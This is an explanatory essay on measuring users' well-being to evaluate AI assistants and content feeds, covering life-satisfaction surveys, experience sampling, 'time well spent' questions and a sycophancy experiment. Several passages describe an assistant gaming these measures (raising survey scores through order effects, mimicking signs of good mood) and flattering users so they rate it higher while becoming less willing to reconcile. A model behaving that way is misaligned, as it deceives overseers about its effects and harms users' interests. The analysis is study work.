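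The value of an effect depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the gain from the friendlier assistant fades steadily to zero over the six months, it comes to 5,000 WELLBYs, half the earlier figure. A company that measured the gain in the first month and assumed it would last a year would overestimate the total by a factor of four. *CEP wellbeing coefficient database* (Frayman, Krekel and colleagues, 2026) collects 123 estimates of how life circumstances affect well-being and lists any evidence on adaptation beside each one.

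However, a fading score is hard to interpret. The assistant may have stopped helping, or it may still be helping users who now take the help for granted. Users may also have become more ambitious, much as the women in Andhra Pradesh became more discontented as their circumstances improved. The company would need another measure, such as how often users see their friends, to tell which had happened.

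### Whether the answers can be averaged

All the calculations so far assume that a move from 3 to 4 matters as much as a move from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everybody, as the Treasury's guidance acknowledges. But the answers give only an order. Someone who says 8 is presumably more satisfied than when they said 7, but the numbers don't show by how much.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that it is nearly impossible to establish which of two groups is happier on average, because the steps between answers on a happiness scale may be unequal. If they are, a group with a lower average score could have higher average well-being. The ranking is reliable only if it holds however the scale is stretched, and they think real data will hardly ever meet that condition. The usual statistical models avoid the problem only if well-being is spread equally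 widely in both groups. Bond and Lang reversed the standard result in each of nine well-known areas of happiness research by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible.

An invented result for the AI assistant shows how this works. The new version raises the average score from 7.00 to 7.02, but it helps some users and harms others, so the standard deviation rises from 2.00 to 2.05. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that steps near the bottom of the scale matter more than steps near the top. One way to write this is to let a score *h* stand for a well-being of −*e*<sup>−*ch*</sup>, where a larger *c* gives the low steps more weight. The old version then comes out better whenever

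$$c > \frac{2(\mu_1 - \mu_0)}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.02}{2.05^2 - 2.00^2} \approx 0.2$$

where *μ* is the average score, *σ* is the standard deviation, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new versions. With *c* at 0.2, a fall from 3 to 2 is about 2.7 times as bad as a fall from 8 to 7. Plenty of people would accept that, and they should keep the old version. The Treasury's method, which counts every point equally, favours the new one.

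If the new version had raised the average by a whole point, with the same change in spread, each step down the scale would have to be almost 20,000 times as bad as the step above it to reverse the result, which nobody believes. Bond and Lang's objection is therefore strongest against small differences between groups with different spreads, and changes to AI products will mostly produce small differences.

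Defenders of these ratings argue that they predict behavior. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia over several decades. As people's ratings of a part of their lives, such as a job or a relationship, fell, their likelihood of later leaving it rose in nearly a straight line. A single rating also predicted people's actions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about them.

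A nearly straight line would be a strange coincidence if the steps on the scale were very unequal. But it doesn't prove that they are roughly equal, because the tendency to quit might also rise unevenly as well-being falls, and the two uneven patterns could cancel out. Much of the evidence also concerns satisfaction with a job or a partner, which people can leave. No equivalent action would test a rating of life as a whole.

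Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, examine the assumption that a point on the scale means the same for everyone. They gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, such as rating an image, that should have the same answer for everyone. Suppose that most people rate two images 2 and 8, while one cautious person rates them 4 and 7, using three points for a difference that others spread over six. If that person rates their life in the same way, their 7 corresponds to other people's 8, and their 5 to other people's 4. The researchers found substantial differences of this kind, related to demographic characteristics, and correcting for them changed some standard results. The correction makes people's scales comparable, provided that they rate their lives as they rate images, but the steps on the common scale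 could still be unequal.

An A/B test avoids part of this problem. Random assignment puts similar numbers of cautious raters in each group, so their habits cancel out unless the product changes them. A feed full of other people's holidays might change how users rate their lives by raising their standard for a 10. A company worried about this could also ask both groups the calibration questions. To deal with unequal steps, it could publish the whole distribution of answers and check whether the result holds when low scores count for more.

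### Using it on an AI system

Life satisfaction scores are too slow and too coarse to train a system on. Each score is for a person, not an answer or a post, and reflects everything that has happened to them. The effect of a single chatbot reply would be undetectable, since even the financial crisis, according to Deaton, could be expected to have only small, hard-to-detect effects on such measures.

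When survey data is scarce, companies already train models to predict people's answers from their behaviour, and they could try this with life satisfaction. It would probably fail because satisfied people differ from dissatisfied people in their health, work and marriages, so the model would mostly learn to recognise who is satisfied. A feed ranked by its predictions might show everyone the posts that healthy, married people with good jobs tend to like. That could raise the predicted score without making any user healthier or helping anyone find work.

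Training an assistant on the survey answers would risk teaching it to raise scores without improving users' lives. An assistant that talked about a user's blessings just before a survey might raise their score more through the order effect than it could by improving their life for a year. Using the answers only to judge finished versions of the assistant reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

One strength of life satisfaction as an evaluation signal is that it covers effects nobody thought to ask about, such as lost sleep or neglected friends, as long as they affect how people judge their lives. Another is that it can rule out large harms. If the company tests a change and finds no difference in average satisfaction, with a margin of error of 0.02 points, it can be fairly sure that the change hasn't lowered the average by 0.1 points. It can't conclude that the change is harmless, because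 an average loss of 0.02 points among a million users would still add up to 20,000 WELLBYs a year.

Product changes whose effects are too small to detect individually might have a detectable combined effect. To test them together, a company could leave a random group of users on last year's version of the product, and ask them and everyone else about their lives every few months, outside the app. The average score and the share of people at 4 or below could then serve as guardrails, with a review before the next release if either clearly worsened. The comparison would not identify which of the year's changes was responsible, so the review would need evidence about what users were doing and how they felt at the time.

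## Experienced well-being: sampling feelings during daily life

Experienced well-being is how a person feels from moment to moment, added up or averaged over time. The most direct way to measure it is experience sampling, in which people answer questions at random moments about how they feel and what they are doing. Their answers can show patterns that a rating of life as a whole would hide, for example that an app cheers people up at lunch but leaves them miserable late at night.

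### Prompts and diaries

*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how a project collected about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Participants gave their usual waking hours and chose how many prompts they wanted, with three a day as the default. A computer divided the day into that many intervals and picked a random time in each. At those times, participants received the question "How do you feel right now?" on their phones and answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". The times have to be random because people who choose when to answer might pick quiet moments, which may not be typical of their day.

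The Day Reconstruction Method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues introduced in 2004, avoids interrupting people during the day. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and note when each began and ended. For each episode, they report what they were doing, who was with them and how strongly they felt various emotions. The method covers the whole day but relies on memory. The Texan women whose life satisfaction Krueger and Schkade measured twice also filled in these diaries. Their feelings, weighted by the length of each episode, had a correlation of 0.64 across the two weeks, slightly above the 0.59 for life satisfaction. Some of the remaining variation was probably real, because the women's experiences can differ from one week to the next.

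### Adding up a day

Kahneman proposed using the hedonists' integral to measure how well a period went, which in practice means multiplying each feeling by the hours it lasted and adding up the results. Here is a short day with invented ratings from −5 (very bad) to 5 (very good), where 0 is neutral:

| Episode | Hours | Feeling | Hours × feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Working | 7 | 1 | 7 |
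| Dinner with friends | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Scrolling a feed | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 12 | | 11 |

The average feeling is 11 divided by 12, or about 0.9. An estimate from five random prompts would have a typical error of about 0.8 points. With 35 prompts over a week of such days, the error would fall to about 0.3.

The total makes sense only if 0 is neutral. On a scale from 0 to 10, an extra hour of misery rated 2 would raise the total. The total also treats two hours at 1 as equal to one hour at 2, so the objection that steps on a scale may be unequal applies here too.

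### What memory keeps

People don't calculate this sum when they look back on a day. According to the peak–end rule, they rely mostly on the most intense moment and the last one, and pay little attention to how long anything lasted. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, 1993) reports that a weighted average of the peak and final ratings was a good predictor of how viewers later judged films, even though one version of each film was three times as long as the other.

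With equal weights, the rule predicts a rating of 1.5 for the day in the table, halfway between 4 and −1. Two more hours of scrolling would lower the total from 11 to 9 but leave the prediction unchanged. If the scrolling came before the dinner, the prediction would rise to 4 with no change in the total.

In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested the rule on 682 outpatients. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every 60 seconds during the examination. For a random half, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which hurt less than the earlier stages. These patients rated the final minutes at 1.7 on average, against 2.5 in the other group. They later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant too, at 4.4 against 4.9 on a 10-centimetre line, although the extra minutes could only have added to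 their pain.

The effect on later behavior was less certain. Over the following years, 53% of these patients returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for medical history, the odds of returning were 41% higher, with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%.

Patients also remembered more than the peak and the end. Their later ratings correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33). The correlation with duration was only 0.10. So patients had a fair idea of how bad the procedure had been on average, but their ratings took little account of how long it lasted.

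The peak-end rule also holds outside hospitals. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) compared 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people with the same people's later summaries, and found that peaks and endings disproportionately influenced the summaries. How strongly they did so depended on the wording of the later question. A company that asks users on Sunday how they felt that week is therefore measuring something different from how they felt during the week, and could get more positive answers by making sessions end well.

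### A dispute about income

Feelings and life evaluations can also diverge because different things affect them. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 American responses in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*. People's position on the Cantril ladder kept rising with income, but their feelings on the previous day stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Spending the previous day alone was associated with a drop in positive feelings about seven times as large as the gain associated with high income. On the ladder, the drop associated with being alone was only three-quarters as large as the gain associated with high income. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the questions about feelings and about being alone concerned the same day.

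Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. In his data, collected by prompting people at random times, momentary feeling and life satisfaction both kept rising with the logarithm of income, though income correlated more weakly with feeling (0.09) than with satisfaction (0.17).

The two studies of feelings contradicted each other, so Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the prompt data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral facilitator. They suspected that the yes-or-no questions in the 2010 study could detect misery but couldn't distinguish contentment from delight, since people with high incomes already averaged 89% of the maximum on the positive questions. If so, the plateau should appear in Killingsworth's data only among unhappy people.

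To check, they compared people at the same point in the happiness distribution of each income group, instead of group averages. At the 15th percentile, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then flattened. In the middle of the distribution it rose steadily, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000. These opposite changes in slope had cancelled out in the average, which looked like a straight line. All the differences were small. Median happiness was about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000, on a 100-point scale.

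A test of an AI assistant could mislead in the same way. Average mood might improve while the unhappiest users gain nothing, so a company should also compare the lower end of the distribution. Yes-or-no questions about sadness or worry might make a reasonable guardrail, but they would miss most improvements among people already fairly happy.

### Twitter, five times a day

For *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (2024), Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht sent 252 American Twitter users five prompts a day for a week in 2021. Each prompt asked whether they had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes and how they felt. The researchers compared each person's answers after using Twitter with the same person's answers at other times. After Twitter use, well-being was 0.10 standard deviations lower, outrage 0.19 higher and sense of belonging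 0.11 higher. In-person conversation was associated with a 0.15 standard deviation increase in well-being.

Frequent Twitter users were lonelier than occasional users, but people were not detectably lonelier than usual just after using Twitter. Lonely people may therefore use Twitter more. An ordinary survey, which would not compare people with themselves, might have made it look as if Twitter had harmed them.

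The study can't establish whether people's feelings changed before or after they visited Twitter. The researchers adjusted for how people had felt at the previous prompt, but that prompt could have been hours earlier, and someone may open Twitter because their afternoon has gone badly. Well-being fell most, by 0.25 standard deviations, when people used Twitter to distract themselves from stress, which would also be expected if the stress came first.

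Random assignment can establish the direction of causation. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what desktop users saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months and found no effect on well-being among 9,386 participants. They altered the ranking without taking anyone off the platforms, so their result doesn't contradict the Twitter study. A company could combine the two designs by randomly assigning users to different versions of a feed and asking them during the day how they feel.

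### Prompting the users of AI

Studies that prompt AI users at random moments to report their feelings are hard to find. Researchers have more often asked people how they feel right after a conversation. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), for example, compared people who discussed a series of topics with a chatbot to people who wrote about them in a journal. The chatbot group felt happier afterwards, especially when the topic was negative. Ratings taken right after a conversation don't measure how people feel later in the day.

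Other researchers survey people weeks or months apart. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice and linked sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being through less contact with other people. Its well-being score combined life satisfaction with feelings, loneliness and social support. Prompting people at random times could also show the order of events within a day, such as whether users turn to the companion after a lonely afternoon or cancel plans to talk to it.

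### Missed prompts and the effect of asking

People ignore many prompts. The median participant in Killingsworth's project answered 72% of them, and the Twitter users answered about 25 of 35 on average. If people missed prompts at random, the gaps would only add noise, but a person in the middle of an argument is unlikely to stop and fill in a survey, so the data may underrepresent such moments.

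Suppose a user feels good 70% of the time and bad 30% of the time, and rates her good moments 7 and her bad ones 3. Her true average is 5.8. If she answers 80% of the survey prompts in good moments and 50% in bad ones, she answers 71% overall, much like the people in these studies, and her recorded average is about 6.2. In an A/B test, this error cancels out as long as both groups miss the same kinds of prompt. But if a new assistant absorbs her so much in bad moments that she answers only 40% of the prompts then, her recorded average rises by another 0.14 points even though she feels no better. That is about 0.08 standard deviations, nearly as large as the Twitter effect.

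Frequent questions may also change what people feel or do. Someone who has to report five times a day that she is scrolling may start to scroll less. Killingsworth's project asked about the moment just before the signal, which should keep annoyance at the interruption from affecting the answer. In the Twitter study, people who said they hadn't been on Twitter got filler questions, so nobody could shorten the survey by saying no. A company could send some users five prompts a day and others one, and compare how the two groups' answers change over time.

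### Reading mood from text and sensors

Even willing users answer only a few prompts a day, far too few to provide a training signal for every reply or post. Companies therefore have a reason to infer mood from data they already hold. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated search for emotional cues in over 3 million conversations, more than any survey could cover.

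But the words people type may not match how they feel. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) tested a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills, and compared users' mood ratings with a language model's reading of their messages. Average sentiment improved on every day with data according to the model, while average mood improved on 65.5% of days according to users' ratings. For an ordinary chatbot, the figures were 82.1% and 53.6%. The two measures covered somewhat different sets of sessions, but the gap is wide enough to make text a doubtful substitute for asking people how they feel. People may write more cheerfully towards the end of a conversation out of politeness, or because the exercise calls for positive words.

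Watches and phones can record heart rate, sweating and movement. *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (Site and Lipping, 2026) reviews attempts to infer mental states from such data. In laboratories, researchers have reported accuracies of about 95% to 99% for detecting stress or social anxiety. The figures are lower in daily life. One study used phone data to detect anxiety, depression and other conditions in adolescents, with accuracies of 74% to 86%. Another put motion and sound sensors in a retirement community and reached 83.7% accuracy for a group of targets that included mood and social isolation. Few of these studies tried to track ordinary hour-to-hour changes in mood, as experience sampling does.

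A detector with 80% accuracy can also give mostly false warnings when bad moments are uncommon. Suppose a person feels bad in 100 out of 1,000 moments, and the detector correctly classifies 80% of the bad moments and 80% of the good ones. It flags 80 bad moments and 180 good ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings are wrong. A company could correct an average for these errors if it knew how often they occurred, but the correction would stop working once an assistant learned to produce the signs of a good mood.

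### Comfort or choir practice

A woman whose relationship has just ended might talk to an assistant for half an hour every night. A soothing assistant comforts her and agrees that her former partner was to blame. A challenging one questions her belief that nobody will want her again, and keeps suggesting that she go back to the choir she gave up. If her mood rises by 2 points during the soothing conversations and falls by 1 point during the challenging ones, ratings at the end of each conversation would clearly favour the soothing assistant.

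Over eight weeks, the soothing conversations add 56 point-hours to the sum of her feelings and the challenging ones subtract 28. In the fifth week, the challenging assistant persuades her to rejoin the choir, where she spends two hours a week feeling 3 points better than she would at home. That adds 24 point-hours by the end of the eighth week, so the soothing assistant is still ahead by 60. Six months after the breakup, she would rate her life 7 out of 10 with the challenging assistant, because she has friends again, and 6 with the soothing one.

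How far the two measures disagree depends on what happens after the eighth week. If she stops using either assistant, the choir goes on adding 6 point-hours a week and closes the gap in ten weeks. The early sampling was accurate but ended too soon, and a second round at six months would agree with her life evaluation. But if the soothing conversations continue every night, they add 7 point-hours a week, and the choir never catches up. The sum of her feelings then always favours the conversations, even though her own judgement of her life favours the choir, and more data won't resolve the conflict.

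Real users may not find a challenge so unpleasant. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a sustained reduction in distress after one session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup, with a follow-up a week later. Participants rated their willingness to recommend the chatbot at 7.9 out of 10, while the control group gave their app 5.8. But the control app only asked survey questions, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot did more good than a soothing one would have. Testing that would require a trial with both kinds of chatbot, random prompts asking about people's feelings over the following weeks, and a life-satisfaction question some months later.

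## Time well spent: asking users whether their time was worth it

Time well spent is a user's judgement that a session or an item was worth the time it took. Because this judgement is about something the platform just chose to show, rather than about life as a whole, the platform can use it to decide what to show next. Several large platforms do this.

### Facebook and YouTube

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, popularised the phrase "time well spent" in the mid-2010s. He argued that apps were competing for people's attention when they should help people spend their time as they would wish on reflection. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent" and expected people to spend less time there as a result.

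Facebook's ranking began to favour "meaningful social interactions", such as exchanges between friends and relatives. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls this measure an explicit proxy for well-being, but it was still based on engagement. According to internal documents leaked in 2021 by former employee Frances Haugen, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty.

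One of the emoji was an angry face, so a tap on an infuriating post could count five times as much as a tap on a pleasant one. According to the leaked documents, posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. In an interview for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, a former employee of Facebook's parent company, Meta, recalled publishers saying that Facebook's incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of.

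Facebook also checked whether the change had made people better off. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines public and leaked evidence with the views of staff from seven platforms. It cites a 2018 survey of 100,000 people that compared users who saw the new ranking with a group Facebook had kept off it for six months. General well-being did not differ between the groups. If they were equally large, the margin of error was only about 0.012 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. But publishers who made angrier posts made them for both groups, so the comparison can't detect any effect those posts had on both.

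The formula has changed since then. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020, and in 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. In January 2025 Meta said it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts. Meta now says the feed mixes posts from a user's friends, groups and pages with posts it recommends from elsewhere.

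In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and started counting watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but people came back more in the long run. Since people can watch for hours and regret it, YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the video got four or five. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get people to choose anything below 4 on such scales. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering one unfavourable answer, "not good", and four favourable ones that ran up to "absolutely outstanding".

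### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Platforms can't ask about every video. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou shows a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer at most about once every 50 days.

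Platforms get few answers when they ask users whether their time was well spent, so they use those answers to train a model that predicts everyone else's, with the same technique they use to predict clicks. Five of the seven platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they already used such surveys. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that many surveys only gauge general sentiment and never directly affect a feed, partly because the answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people.

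One platform reported that its predictions correlated only weakly with users' actual answers, typically at about 0.2. Suppose answers on a five-point scale average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the model's prediction for a post is one standard deviation above its average prediction, the expected answer is only 3.7, and the actual answer could easily be 2 or 5. The average answer for 200 such posts would almost certainly be above 3.5 if the model's errors were unrelated to one another. The errors may be related, though, because platforms found that the same model's accuracy differed between subjects such as cats and politics.

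Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, show how a prediction enters a ranking score. The researchers, all at Meta, asked people how likely they were to "return to [Platform] to view more posts like this". Their model estimates the probability *p* that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely", and the final stage of ranking adjusts each video's existing score:

$$\text{final score} = \text{base score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

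The two thresholds are Meta's. The example below sets *α* at 0.05 and *β* at 0.5, and the videos are invented.

| Video | Base score | *p* | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prank that never arrives | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| A football clip | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A guitar lesson | 0.56 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.61 |

The prank video drops from first place to last and the guitar lesson moves to the top. Meta set the upper threshold so that about 80% of promoted videos would actually get a favourable answer. It aimed for 60% accuracy on demotions, so about two in five would be mistakes, but the penalty is small for videos just below the lower threshold.

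### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users wanted

Asking users is worthwhile only if their answers differ from what their clicks already show. Smitha Milli and co-authors tested this on Twitter in February 2023, in an audit that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The users then judged tweets from both sets in random order, without knowing how Twitter had ranked them.

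Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.27). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users preferred the ranked ones by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the latest ones by 0.18. Yet ranking had a large effect on how much people used Twitter. In a long-running test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with a ranked feed.

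The researchers also reordered each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's own answers. The new order contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while keeping attacks on opponents. A feed that people endorse may therefore do little for cohesion, although the 20 or so tweets, half of them picked for engagement, included few civil alternatives. X has since replaced the ranking formula, but the more recent study reported by Stanford HAI suggests that the problem with outrage remains.

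### Potato chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could still lead them to spend time they don't think was worth it. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. Refilling the bowl would be fine if it held salad, but a guest who finishes the chips may love them or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

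In their model, a user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2". After each item, system 1 makes her continue to the next one with probability *p*, whatever system 2 would prefer. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. For every item, she also gives up *W*, the value of what she could have done elsewhere.

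On these assumptions she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once she has had enough, system 1 adds another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which cost her time and give her nothing. The expected value of a session to system 2 is therefore

$$U = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p}$$

Let *v* be 1.5 and *W* be 1. The table compares an original feed with two changes that have the same effect on engagement.

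| Version of the feed | *p* | *q* | Items wanted | Items unwanted | Session length | Value of session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.900 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.900 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

An A/B test that measured session length would show a 40% increase in both cases, even though one change destroyed most of the value and the other added to it. If the company then made the first feed even harder to put down, sessions would lengthen to almost 15 items. Once *p* passed 5/6, a session's value would become negative. The user's reflective side, which decides whether to open the app, would anticipate this and choose not to. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

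A survey could distinguish between the two changes. If a platform asked about random items and the user answered according to her reflective preferences, she would reject about 29% of items in the feed that is hard to put down and none in the other feed. This is the best theoretical argument for asking people whether their time was well spent.

The model also assumes that the reflective side is right. Iyer makes a similar assumption when he says that surveys get closer to what people "want to want". But people can be wrong about what they should want. Someone who says in every survey that he wants more lectures on economics may be happier watching comedy after a long day, and a feed built on his answers would make his evenings worse.

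### Tests on live platforms

Bakhshi and colleagues compared their question about returning with two others, "Was this video worth your time?" and one about how well a video matched the viewer's interests. They gave each question to a separate group of users across 18 countries and collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers per question. They then tried to predict who would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal amount. A model based on behaviour and demographics was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, while adding answers to the "worth your time" question left it at 78%.

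In a 14-day A/B test of the adjusted ranking, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Complaints fell more clearly. Users reported 1.4% less content and pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often. The study calls for some caution because its preprint gives two correlations, 0.63 and 0.58, that lie outside the confidence intervals printed beside them.

Kuaishou's engineers worried that the few survey answers would have too little influence alongside billions of clicks. They trained a small, separate part of the model only on the answers, then used it to shift the main ranking towards videos that people said satisfied them. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent.

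In an earlier 15-day test, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Together these results suggest that surveys provide information that engagement data doesn't, and that ranking by them removes some content people dislike. But no test lasted longer than 15 days, and the published results don't include any measure of how people's lives were going.

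A more ambitious experiment might have filled that gap. In WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, researchers described two years of work with Meta on a feed that would respond to volunteers' feedback over several months. They appear to have published no results by October 2026. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) gives examples of experiments that platforms have run with academics, drawn from the 2020 US election, Twitter and Reddit, but this project isn't among them. Without results, it is unclear whether the feed failed to help or whether the experiment was ever completed.

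### Choosing questions that predict a return

Companies often choose which question to ask users by how well the answers predict retention, meaning whether people come back. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that predicted answers to at least one of their questions correlated with long-term retention, and that this depended on the wording. Bakhshi and colleagues also used retention as their criterion, and by that standard, asking whether a video was worth someone's time is the inferior question. But it is also the one that asks about time well spent, and its failure to improve the retention forecast could equally mean that people return to things that aren't worth their time.

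Meta asks people to forecast their own engagement, so the fact that their answers predict engagement is no evidence that the question measures anything else. A casino could similarly ask departing gamblers how likely they were to come back. Their answers would probably predict their visits very well, but a rise in the score wouldn't be evidence that the casino was doing its customers good, because the most compulsive gamblers would be among the most likely to say they would return.

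The study's wording has moved towards this reading. The 2025 preprint said that clicks and likes fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published version by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) says instead that they fail to capture whether a recommendation helps bring users back to the platform. It describes the results as "short-horizon retention outcomes", although its title still refers to "long-term user value".

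One answer improved the prediction of who would return by five percentage points, but in the live test, ranking by predicted answers increased sessions by just 0.03%. This is probably partly because the answers identify people who are already keen on the platform, who say they will come back and do so whatever video they see next. A model trained to predict life satisfaction would have the same problem.

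Jonathan Stray, interviewed alongside Iyer, defends retention on the reasonable grounds that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Measuring retention can also reveal damage that doesn't show up in clicks. Facebook once removed many of its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active.

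Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this reply up to a point. A user opens the app only if she expects to gain more from a session than she gives up for it, so her return is better evidence that she values the app than a long session is. But she returns for a net gain of 1 just as she does for a net gain of 5, so retention would reveal a problem only once the gain fell below zero. If she opens the app out of habit, before her reflective side has considered whether to, she may keep returning even then.

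Other ways of choosing questions have similar faults. Kuaishou validated its questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video, and dissatisfied viewers less. This is a sensible way to check that people aren't tapping at random, but a video that people finish, share and regret would count as evidence against the questionnaire, even though the questionnaire is meant to find such videos. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked the question "Is this good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way may produce a better feed, but the question then mainly justifies a decision the company has already made.

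Some platforms ask people about their last session when they next open the app. This gives them time to reflect, but it leaves out anyone who found the session so worthless that they never came back. Asking by email the next day would reach some of those people.

A company that wanted a measure of well-being could instead choose its question by testing several candidates on a panel of users, following the same people's feelings and life satisfaction for some months, and keeping the question whose answers best predicted changes in them. This would be expensive because the effects are likely to be small. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of 0.02 reliably takes around 40,000 people in each group. Large platforms have enough users for that, but small ones generally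 don't.

Even a well-chosen question will make little difference if the company launches only the changes that also increase use. In both recent tests, people used the app slightly more and complained slightly less, so neither company had to choose between use and satisfaction. The harder case is a feed that people visit 1% less often but consider a better use of their time. A company that would cancel this feed because visits had fallen is targeting retention and using its survey to predict it. When Zuckerberg predicted in 2018 that people would spend less time on Facebook, he accepted that this could count as success.

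## Approval in the moment and later outcomes among chatbot users

Chatbot companies can quickly learn whether users like an answer from thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and return visits. Training on this approval is fairly safe if people who like an answer usually end up better off. Testing whether they do requires recording both what users think of a conversation and how they fare afterwards. Few studies have done both, but several experiments have addressed part of the question.

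### Flattery after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a situation much like the invented quarrel over a birthday dinner. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, or a version that endorsed them less often. Immediately afterwards, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

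| Question | Difference made by the sycophantic version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How far were you in the right? | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| How willing are you to repair the conflict? | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| How good were the responses? | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two versions on ratings and likely return visits would launch the sycophantic one, even though it made people less inclined to reconcile.

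In another experiment, 804 people read a dilemma in which most people had judged the user to be in the wrong, followed by an AI model's answer. Sycophantic answers lowered willingness to repair the conflict by 1.34 points and raised the rating of the answer by 0.64. This may be because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider their point of view. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, covering three experiments with 2,405 people.

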